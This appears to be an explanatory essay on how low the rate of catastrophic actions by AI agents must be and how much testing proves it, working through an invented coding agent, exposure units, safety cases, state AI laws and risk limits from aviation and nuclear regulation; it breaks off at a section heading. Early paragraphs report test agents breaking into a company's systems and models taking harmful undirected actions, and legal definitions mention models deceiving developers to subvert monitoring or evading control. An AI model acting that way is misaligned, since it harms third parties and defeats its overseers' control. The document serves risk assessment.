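# Acceptable rates of catastrophic actions by AI agents, and how much testing they require

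## Why a very small failure rate can still be too high

An acceptable rate of catastrophic actions is a limit on how often an AI agent may cause very severe harm, expressed as at most one such failure in a stated number of tasks, hours or years of use. The limit has to be much lower than most people would expect, because agents are used far more than they are tested. A developer tests an agent on thousands of tasks, perhaps millions, while its users may run billions in a year, so a failure that never appeared in testing can still happen many times in use. Anyone claiming that such an agent is safe enough has to decide how much risk to accept, then show that the agent stays under that limit, using far fewer test runs than its users will make.

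The question became practical in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted several further incidents, one involving a website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic lists as the first risk factor in its stock-market prospectus that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*).

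### Agents, actions, episodes and exposure

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), exchanges with a chatbot are mostly short and self-contained, whereas an agent can work on its own for minutes or hours, calling tools and adjusting its approach as results come back.

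An action is one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. Most actions are harmless. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions. Even an irreversible action is usually no worse than an email to a customer.

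A catastrophic action is an action, or a sequence of actions, that causes harm above a stated severity level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, whose steps could each look acceptable while the whole run led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Checking the steps one at a time could miss this, so it often makes sense to count episodes rather than steps. An episode is one task that an agent works through from start to finish. Researchers also call a test episode a rollout.

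Episodes are hard to count. Anthropic can group requests into sessions of agent work for Claude Code, its own coding agent, but has no reliable way to do this for requests from customers' software. A developer may therefore have a good count of the actions its model takes in a month but only a poor estimate of how many tasks they make up.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, and there can be more instances than users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports, from usage data for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. OpenAI reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which requires several instances in parallel. Many instances usually share one model, so a flaw in the model is present in all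 of them.

The last of these terms is exposure, the amount of use over which risk builds up. It can be measured in actions, episodes, agent-hours or years, and a failure rate means little unless the unit is clear. If an episode contains a hundred actions, one failure per million actions is a rate about a hundred times higher than one failure per million episodes.

Use of AI agents has been growing quickly. Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly active users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) gives a self-reported figure of more than 10 million in July for Codex and a newer product for office tasks together. By December, OpenAI was offering always-on agents, which act without waiting for a prompt, on its $20-a-month plan,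 according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the number of episodes doubles while the failure rate per episode stays the same, the expected number of failures also doubles, so an agent that was safe enough in January can exceed its limit by June.

### A coding agent as the running example

One set of round numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The agent below is invented, and so are all its figures.

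This example uses a coding agent with 1 million instances. Each instance works through 10 episodes a day, and each episode takes 30 minutes and 100 actions. The deployment therefore runs 10 million episodes a day, or 3.65 billion episodes and 365 billion actions a year. The developer has set a risk ceiling of a 1 in 100 chance that the deployment causes a catastrophe in a given year. This ceiling is an assumption for the calculation, not a recommendation.

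The example assumes a million instances, or one for every five weekly users that Codex had in June. Ten half-hour episodes a day come to 35 hours of work a week per instance. Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a slightly different measure but of the same order, and the heaviest users within OpenAI far exceed both figures. The half-hour length of an episode is the least certain assumption. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that only about one turn in a thousand ran beyond 42 minutes. But one task can take many turns, and users handed over longer tasks as the year went on.

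### The true rate, the observed rate and the upper bound

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 test episodes and sees no catastrophe. The observed rate, failures divided by episodes, is zero. The true rate is how often the agent would fail over an unlimited number of episodes of the same kind. It cannot be measured directly, and it may still be above zero after 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

The test does support an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a given confidence level (95% unless stated otherwise). For 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. A clean result would be even less likely at higher rates, so the developer can rule those out at 95% confidence, but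 not lower rates.

An upper bound is easy to misread as an estimate. A run of 1,000 episodes without a failure would be unsurprising whether the agent in this test fails once in 3,000 episodes or once in 300 billion. The bound also assumes that the test episodes resemble real use and that the developer would have noticed any failure.

### The gap between testing and deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the mismatch in numbers for language models in general: evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test can miss a failure because its queries differ in kind from the ones that users send. Jones and colleagues point out that it can also miss one when the queries do not differ at all, simply because there are too few of them. If each use i of a model has its own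 small probability pᵢ of a bad result, the chance of at least one bad result in n uses is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Their experiments concern single queries and answers, but the formula also holds for episodes. When every episode has the same probability p of failure, the formula for n episodes simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to n × p as long as n × p is well below one. In that range, ten times the use brings about ten times the risk. The increase slows as the chance of a failure approaches certainty.

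Suppose the developer of the coding agent runs a test of 1 million episodes. This is an enormous test by the standards that Jones and colleagues describe, but the deployed agent completes the same number of episodes in 2.4 hours.

| True rate of catastrophe per episode | Chance that the test shows no catastrophe | Catastrophes expected in a year of deployment | Chance of at least one in the year |
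|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 3,650 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 36.5 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 3.65 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 0.365 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.999% | 0.0365 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 99.9999% | 0.00365 | 0.4% |

An agent that causes a catastrophe once in a billion episodes would pass the test 999 times out of 1,000, and would then very probably cause one within its first year. To stay under the ceiling of 1 in 100, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 365 billion. The clean test supports an upper bound of only 3 in 1 million, which would allow about 11,000 catastrophes over a year of deployment. The agent may not be anywhere near that bad, but the test alone can't rule it out. The developer needs to show a failure rate about a million times lower than the bound it has shown.

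The table treats episodes as independent, but real episodes are not. Instances that share a model can also share a trigger, such as a software update that reaches all of them on the same morning, so failures can cluster. For the same average number of failures, clustering makes both years with no failures and years with many failures more likely. The last column would therefore be somewhat too high, and the bad years would be worse than it suggests.

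An average failure rate also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across episodes. A rate of 1 in a billion could mean that every episode carries the same tiny chance of disaster, or that one episode in a billion is of a kind in which the agent nearly always fails. The expected number of disasters per year is the same in both cases. Jones and colleagues argue that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. If that holds for agents, testing on a large random sample of ordinary tasks is a poor way to find the risk.

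The relevant rate of catastrophe is the rate with safeguards in place, and good safeguards may lower it a great deal. Anthropic found that 80% of the actions in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. But if the same share held for the coding agent, it would still take 73 billion actions a year with no visible safeguard, though some of these may have protections further along that Anthropic could not observe. The developer would also have to show how often the safeguards fail, which again means estimating the rate of rare events from limited tests.

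In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible environment and that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests before deployment had not captured, and it paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards. Rarity may not be the only reason the earlier tests missed this behaviour. They were meant for shorter tasks, and running more of them might not have revealed it.

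### From a rate to a safety case

Test counts alone cannot support the claim, so a developer needs an argument that combines them with other evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the format that nuclear power and aviation use for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument convinces. For the coding agent, the scope would be 1 million instances with the workload given above and a specific set of safeguards, and the objective would be the ceiling of 1 in 100 per year. The argument would have to explain why the test episodes and the developer's other evidence are enough to meet that objective.

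Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective of keeping the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. That limit is 100,000 times stricter than the coding agent's ceiling, though a developer might well apply the looser figure to a less severe event. They also report the main criticism of safety cases, which is that an adequate one is very difficult to write or review and a poor one can give false assurance. This criticism is especially strong when the case rests on a rate like 1 in 365 billion, which no one will ever observe directly.

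The developer first defines the catastrophic event and chooses a unit for counting exposure. It then sets a ceiling on total risk, which it can compare with what other developers and regulators state today, and divides that ceiling among hazards, safeguards and instances. This gives a target rate, the highest failure rate per unit of exposure that keeps the deployment under the ceiling. The developer next works out how many test episodes it needs to show that the agent meets the target. For the coding agent, the number is roughly a trillion. No developer will run that many, and the tests it does run may not represent real use. It therefore has to correct for unrepresentative tests, estimate rare failures from fewer runs, and release the agent in stages so that early use adds to the evidence, before it can say what the resulting rate establishes.

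## Defining the event and choosing the unit

A target rate such as 1 in 365 billion episodes has two parts: the event that counts as a failure and the unit of exposure. Small changes to either can make the same agent look many times safer, so a developer needs to define both before setting the rate.

### What California and New York call a catastrophe

Two American states have written a severity level into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

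The severity level is the same in both laws, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California text, with the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) makes clear. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

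- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York and California both started from a higher casualty figure. An earlier New York text, which the State Senate also publishes, required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, and a California State Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53 gives more than 100 deaths. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that moved New York to California's level (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses the same thresholds. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports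 that, as of late November 2026, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

A developer can borrow this severity level, but probably not the whole definition. Suppose the coding agent mistakenly changes the software that sets drug doses in a group of hospitals, and 60 patients die. The accident may well fall outside both laws, because nobody attacked the hospitals, murder and assault generally require intent, and the agent was doing what its user had asked. A risk ceiling should still cover it. In the running example, a catastrophe is therefore any single incident above the legal harm levels, however the agent caused it.

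Neither law's definition explains when many small harms add up to a "single incident" either. Suppose a faulty update leads 10,000 instances to destroy $200,000 worth of customers' data each on the same morning. The total is $2 billion, but a developer that counted each instance's actions separately would find no catastrophes, because none comes near the billion-dollar threshold. It makes more sense to treat harms with a common cause as one incident. A developer also has to decide which losses to include in the total. A fall in share prices does not count under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or, according to the California State Assembly's summary, under SB 53.

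### Counting outcomes, actions or precursors

Both laws define catastrophe by its outcome, which is what people ultimately care about. In a test, however, the hospital is simulated and nobody dies, so the tester has to record actions instead and judge which would have caused a catastrophe in real use. That judgement can be wrong, whether a person or an AI model makes it.

Counting actions rather than outcomes removes the effect of luck. An agent that sends a destructive command to a power station that happens to be offline has failed as badly as one whose command gets through, but a count of outcomes would include only the second. Outcomes can also occur long after the episode ends. Code that an agent wrote in March may bring down a payment system in October.

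Precursors, such as an unauthorised access that did no damage, are more common than catastrophes and so easier to measure. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a further number:

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

If the coding agent produced one precursor per 100,000 episodes, there would be 36,500 precursors in a year. The deployment would stay under its ceiling only if no more than about 1 in 3.65 million of them became a catastrophe. The chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe is hard to estimate, and it can rise when users give agents access to more important systems. Counting precursors also gives developers a reason to look less hard for them, because finding fewer improves their record.

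Both laws also cover some lesser events. Under both, a "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures even one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if this causes no harm, as long as it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's main definition counts the theft or alteration of model weights (a model's trained parameters) only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the part on reports by employees, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also counts property damage.

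For the coding agent, it makes sense to state the ceiling in terms of outcomes and to count dangerous actions in tests. Precursors should be recorded separately, because counting them as catastrophes would mix events of very different severity.

### Keeping frequency apart from severity

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the breach is. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks for general assistants and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. An AI model checked the agents' work for breaches. The rules for the customer-service tasks included verifying the customer's identity and charging the right amount.

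Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a breach. Their severity score covers only the tasks with one. Each of those tasks gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst breach, and the score is one minus the average weight. The two combine into

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average weight of those tasks).

An agent that commits a minor breach in 40% of its tasks gets the same combined score, 0.90, as one that commits a severe breach in 10%, although most people would much rather employ the first. The severity score can also mislead on its own. If an agent commits 19 minor breaches and one severe breach in 100 tasks, and its developer eliminates 15 of the minor ones, the agent is safer, but its severity score drops from 0.71 to 0.60 because the severe breach makes up a larger share of the remaining breaches.

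Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

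These weights would not work for catastrophes. The top weight is only four times the bottom one, so a leaked customer record and a billion-dollar loss could both score 1. A developer concerned with the most severe incidents would do better to report a separate rate for each severity level, such as the rate of incidents costing more than $10,000, more than $1 million, and so on up to the catastrophic level.

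### Five units of exposure

Actions are the easiest unit to count, and a safeguard that approves or blocks commands works at this level. A rate per action gives the chance that one action causes a catastrophe, but it misses harm that builds up over several actions that each look acceptable. Extra harmless actions also dilute the rate. If an update makes the coding agent read many more files before each change, so that an episode takes 200 actions instead of 100, the rate per action halves while the yearly risk stays the same.

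An episode is closer to what a user asks for, and it is what a tester runs. But a rate per episode ignores length, so a five-minute task counts as much as a five-hour one. An always-on agent may also have no obvious point at which an episode ends. And a developer can lower the rate without changing the agent by splitting tasks. If it starts a new session for every subtask, so that each half-hour job of the coding agent becomes ten three-minute episodes, the rate per episode falls to about a tenth. The lower rate looks like an improvement unless someone multiplies it by the number of episodes, which is ten times larger.

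Agent-hours deal better with tasks of different lengths, and they allow comparison with industries that state limits by the hour, such as aviation with its flight-hours. But the amount of work an agent does in an hour can vary widely. If faster chips let the coding agent finish an episode in 15 minutes instead of 30, the rate per hour doubles even though each task is as safe as before. A developer could also report a lower rate by counting the hours an agent spends waiting for its user to reply.

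A limit per deployment applies to a whole release, meaning a particular model with its safeguards and users. This is the natural unit for a decision to launch, but it doesn't account for the release's size or duration. A developer that replaces its model every month and allows each version a 1% chance of catastrophe accepts about an 11% chance over the year.

A yearly limit stays the same however the developer divides up the work, and it is the unit that matters most to the people exposed to the risk. However, no one can run a test that lasts a deployment-year before launch, and the developer can still reduce the total counted against each limit by treating each product as a separate deployment. A yearly limit also requires an agent that does twice as much useful work to be twice as safe per task, which arguably penalises success. That objection is fair if the agent replaces human work that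 carried its own risks, but the people who might be harmed still face twice the risk if use doubles and the rate per task does not fall.

For the coding agent, the ceiling of 1 in 100 per year converts as follows.

| Unit | Exposure in a year | Target rate | The same rate as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 365 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 36.5 trillion |
| Episode | 3.65 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1 in 365 billion |
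| Agent-hour | 1.825 billion | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1 in 182.5 billion |
| Deployment, for one year | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

All of these describe the same level of safety. The action figure looks 200 times stricter than the agent-hour figure only because the agent takes 200 actions an hour.

### What the conversion assumes

To get from a yearly ceiling R to a target rate p, the developer turns around the earlier formula for n episodes, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ or roughly n × p:

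p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), which is roughly R / n.

The approximation always gives a stricter target than the exact formula. For a ceiling of 1%, the approximation gives 2.74 × 10⁻¹² per episode and the exact formula gives 2.75 × 10⁻¹², a difference too small to measure. For a ceiling of 50%, the exact target would be 39% higher than the approximate one.

The exact formula assumes that episodes fail independently, but they don't, because instances share a model. Even so, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the expected number, n × p. If the true average rate is at the target, the yearly chance is therefore at most 1%.

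The assumption of a constant rate is more of a problem. The calculation still holds if episodes differ from each other, as long as p is their true average. But converting a rate per action into a rate per episode also assumes that the thousandth action in an episode is as safe as the tenth. It may be less safe, because by then the agent may have gained access to more systems, built on its own earlier mistakes or drifted from the original instructions.

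Suppose the risk of each action is proportional to its position in the episode, so that the hundredth action is 100 times as risky as the first. The risk of a whole episode is then roughly proportional to the sum of the positions, which is 5,050 for 100 actions and 500,500 for 1,000. An episode ten times as long therefore carries about 99 times the risk. If the coding agent exactly meets its target at 100 actions per episode and users then switch to tasks of 1,000 actions, the agent takes the same 365 billion actions a year in a tenth as many episodes. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.01 to about 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9%, nine times the ceiling.

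The growth pattern in this example is invented. Long episodes could instead be safer per action than short ones, if most trouble comes from misread instructions at the start. Rabanser and colleagues score whole tasks, so their results don't show which pattern is right. Until a developer has measured how risk changes during an episode, it should state the range of episode lengths to which its rate applies.

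### Per demand or per hour

Safety engineers already use two units for different kinds of equipment. Their general standard for electronic and programmable systems, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest. Each level has one band for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often or continuously.

| Level | Acts rarely: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
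|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

An emergency shutdown valve is typical of functions that act rarely. It may break without anyone noticing until the next inspection, and the break does harm only if an emergency comes first. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that the valve is broken in an emergency. If the valve breaks at a rate of λ per hour and engineers inspect it every T hours, that chance averages about λ × T / 2. With one break per million hours and a yearly inspection, the chance is about 0.4%, which is level 2.

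A dangerous fault in a driverless train's speed control, by contrast, creates danger almost at once, so engineers use the rate of such faults per hour without multiplying by a number of demands. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the hourly bands for railways. On the Copenhagen Metro, it reports, speed control is a level 4 function and door control is level 3. IEC 61508 sets one demand a year as the boundary between measuring failures per demand and measuring them per hour. The two columns roughly agree at that frequency, since a year has nearly 10,000 hours.

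Papers use different units for safety integrity levels (SILs), and the unit is easy to leave out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes SILs in terms of failure on demand, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe them per hour, and Rabanser and colleagues quote a limit of 10⁻⁵ for level 4 with no unit. The unit matters because 10⁻⁵ per demand is the strict end of the highest level, while 10⁻⁵ per hour is the lenient end of the lowest.

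In IEC 61508, a demand is a dangerous situation that calls for protection, so an ordinary coding task is not a demand, even though it starts the agent. The coding agent works five hours a day per instance and can create the danger itself, which makes it much more like the speed control than the valve. A monitor that has to block the agent's dangerous commands is closer to the valve, so it is natural to state its miss rate per dangerous command.

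At 5.5 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour, the coding agent's target is about 180 times stricter than the strict end of the hourly band for level 4. The difference is almost entirely due to the number of instances. A level 4 limit applies to one function in one system. If a million instances each failed once in a billion hours, the strict end of level 4, they would together cause about 1.8 catastrophes a year.

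### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that this kind of arithmetic does not apply to software. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out or radiation damages them, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and go away only when somebody changes the design. Her example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. In her view, measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and a poor way to find the design flaws behind the failures.

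Software engineers meet a SIL differently, by using more rigorous design and checking methods as the level rises. Khlaaf doubts that this is enough for AI, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. A program that always crashes on 29 February and never on any other day has a flaw that isn't random. But if the program receives dates spread evenly over the calendar, it will crash on about 1 in 1,461 of them, and someone who doesn't know about the flaw can estimate that rate by testing. More generally, the failure rate is the share of inputs in real use that make the program fail. With agents, some of the randomness is also inside the system. Rabanser and colleagues set models to their least random setting where they could, and the same agent still often succeeded on one run of a task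 and failed on the next.

I think the reply refutes the claim that software cannot have a failure rate, but it also means that the rate is not a property of the software alone.

A coding agent's failure rate depends on its operational profile, which is the mix of tasks, users and environments it encounters. The rate can therefore change suddenly even if the model does not. For example, a program that crashes on 29 February has a failure rate of zero for a user who only enters dates in June. An attacker who finds an input that makes the agent fail can also send it repeatedly, and the rate measured on ordinary users is then of little use.

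Khlaaf's own remedy, which fits this view quite well, is for developers to define an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. Her risk assessments also combine the severity of a hazard with its likelihood, although she leaves open how to determine that likelihood for AI. As she warns, developers still cannot learn from a measured rate which flaw to fix.

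### A yearly ceiling, tested by the episode

A developer can combine the units by stating the ceiling per year, testing per episode and publishing the number of episodes it expects per year to convert between them. For the coding agent, it would publish the 1% ceiling, the 3.65 billion expected episodes and the resulting target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per episode.

This deals with most of the tricks described above. Splitting tasks lowers the rate per episode but raises the published number of episodes by the same factor. Extra actions and idle hours make no difference. Replacing the model every month doesn't reset the ceiling if the ceiling covers all versions together. If use doubles to 7.3 billion episodes, the target halves, and anyone can check whether the developer's evidence still meets it.

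The arrangement works only if the test and the exposure figure define an episode the same way. A developer that tests half-hour tasks but counts three-minute sessions in deployment will get the wrong answer. Anthropic has had difficulty grouping requests from customers' software, which suggests that even honest developers could make this mistake. Where episodes are hard to count, the developer can publish the number of actions or agent-hours instead and state the conversion it used.

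The published exposure should also show how many episodes fall into each band of length, not just the average length. Suppose 99% of the coding agent's episodes take 50 actions and the remaining 1% take 5,050. The average is still 100, but about half of all actions happen in the long episodes. A test set of typical tasks would include very few of these episodes, so the tests should cover every band.

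The exposure figure is also a forecast when the developer first publishes it. If use grows as fast as it did in 2026, a forecast for the year could be far too low by summer. The developer could set a limit on episodes in advance and commit to reviewing its safety case before use passes that limit.

Neither state's law requires this figure in the transparency reports that accompany a new model. Those reports must cover items such as release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. Rounded totals by length band would probably reveal little more than the user numbers companies already announce, though companies may regard detailed usage data as a trade secret.

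## Setting a ceiling on total risk

A developer needs a reason for its ceiling, because the target rate follows from it. The coding agent's ceiling of 1 in 100 a year was an assumption. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year, the agent would have to fail a tenth as often, and the developer would need about ten times as many test episodes to show that it does.

Other industries have had limits on risk for decades. A developer can copy one of them to set its ceiling, or it can compare its risk with risks that people already live with, weigh the cost of extra safety against the benefit, or leave the choice to the public or a regulator. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed limits in several industries, including aviation, nuclear power and shipping. It concluded that most regulators appear to have copied limits from elsewhere and that few have done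 a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation has the best-known limit. In a large airliner, any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. A failure condition is a state such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults caused it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s.

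The authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight-hour. It roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents, which gave one in 10 million for all systems together. Analysing every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

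10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The calculation started from how safe flying was at the time, then added a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. It was not based on a judgment about how much risk passengers ought to accept. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, a record that AI agents do not have.

The aviation figure to compare with a ceiling on total risk is one in 10 million per hour. A developer could easily copy one in a billion by mistake, but that is the limit for a single failure condition. At one in 10 million per hour, the coding agent would cause about 180 catastrophes a year, because it runs for 1.825 billion agent-hours in that time. These would also be worse than the catastrophes the aviation limit is meant for, since the FAA counts a failure as catastrophic if it kills two or more people.

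The FAA's verbal description of the limit may be a better model. It calls such a failure "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. A coding agent with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 2% chance of causing one over two years in service, so the ceiling roughly fits that description. But the FAA applies the description to each failure condition separately, and an agent that can work on almost any software may have far more than 100 failure conditions.

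The FAA also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The figures cover only hazards that engineers can control statistically. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on flight crews' mistakes, and a coding agent's misjudgment is arguably more like a pilot's error than a mechanical failure.

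### Background risk and limits for one person

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that accidents at a nuclear plant add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes. If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the goal allows the plant to add a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission also compared nuclear power with coal, because coal was the competing way to generate electricity.

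Britain uses fixed limits instead. For nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies a similar scheme to sites that handle dangerous chemicals. HSE inspectors take the same approach when they assess a site's safety case, according to the agency's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025).

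The coding agent would meet these limits easily. Suppose a catastrophe kills 50 people, and any of 500 million people could be among the victims. At a ceiling of 1 in 100, expected deaths are 0.5 a year, so each person's risk is 1 in a billion a year. This is a thousandth of the level Britain treats as broadly acceptable.

But much worse agents would pass too. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 5 million people would only just reach the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per person. Limits on individual risk work for a reactor or a chemical plant, because the people in danger live nearby and each carries a noticeable share of the risk, but they hardly constrain a service that spreads its risk over hundreds of millions of people.

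### Plotting frequency against deaths

Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. They usually do this with an F/N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N.

Suppose a chemical plant is expected to have an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. At 100 deaths, the curve is at 1 in 10,000 a year. At 10 deaths, it is at 11 in 10,000 a year, because both accidents kill at least 10 people. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point.

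*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. By that criterion, the coding agent's ceiling of 1 in 100 a year is 50 times too high. To meet the criterion, the agent's true rate would have to be about 1 catastrophe in 18 trillion episodes, instead of 1 in 365 billion.

The comparison assumes that every catastrophe under the ceiling kills at least 50 people, but in the running example a catastrophe can also consist of serious injuries or a billion-dollar loss. If only 1 catastrophe in 50 killed that many people, the ceiling would just meet HSE's criterion, but the developer would have to provide evidence for that share. The developer would also have to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable, because a risk below the level HSE considers intolerable is not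 automatically acceptable.

A single point on an F/N graph doesn't determine how rare larger disasters should be. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with a slope of −1 means that an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. A slope of −2 means it must be a hundred times rarer, which reflects the view that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. Lines with these two slopes drawn through HSE's point give very different limits.

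| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 or more | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

Real limits vary even more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The highest frequency came from British limits for transporting dangerous substances, and the lowest from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective, 1 in 10 million for 1,000 or more deaths, is within this range. Because the range spans a factor of 100,000, a developer can find a precedent for almost any ceiling, so it should at least explain its choice.

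Limits on societal risk can also be weaker than they appear. HSE states in its guidance for chemical sites that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. It asks operators to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and expects larger ones as old plants close.

### Does a limit for one site fit a worldwide service?

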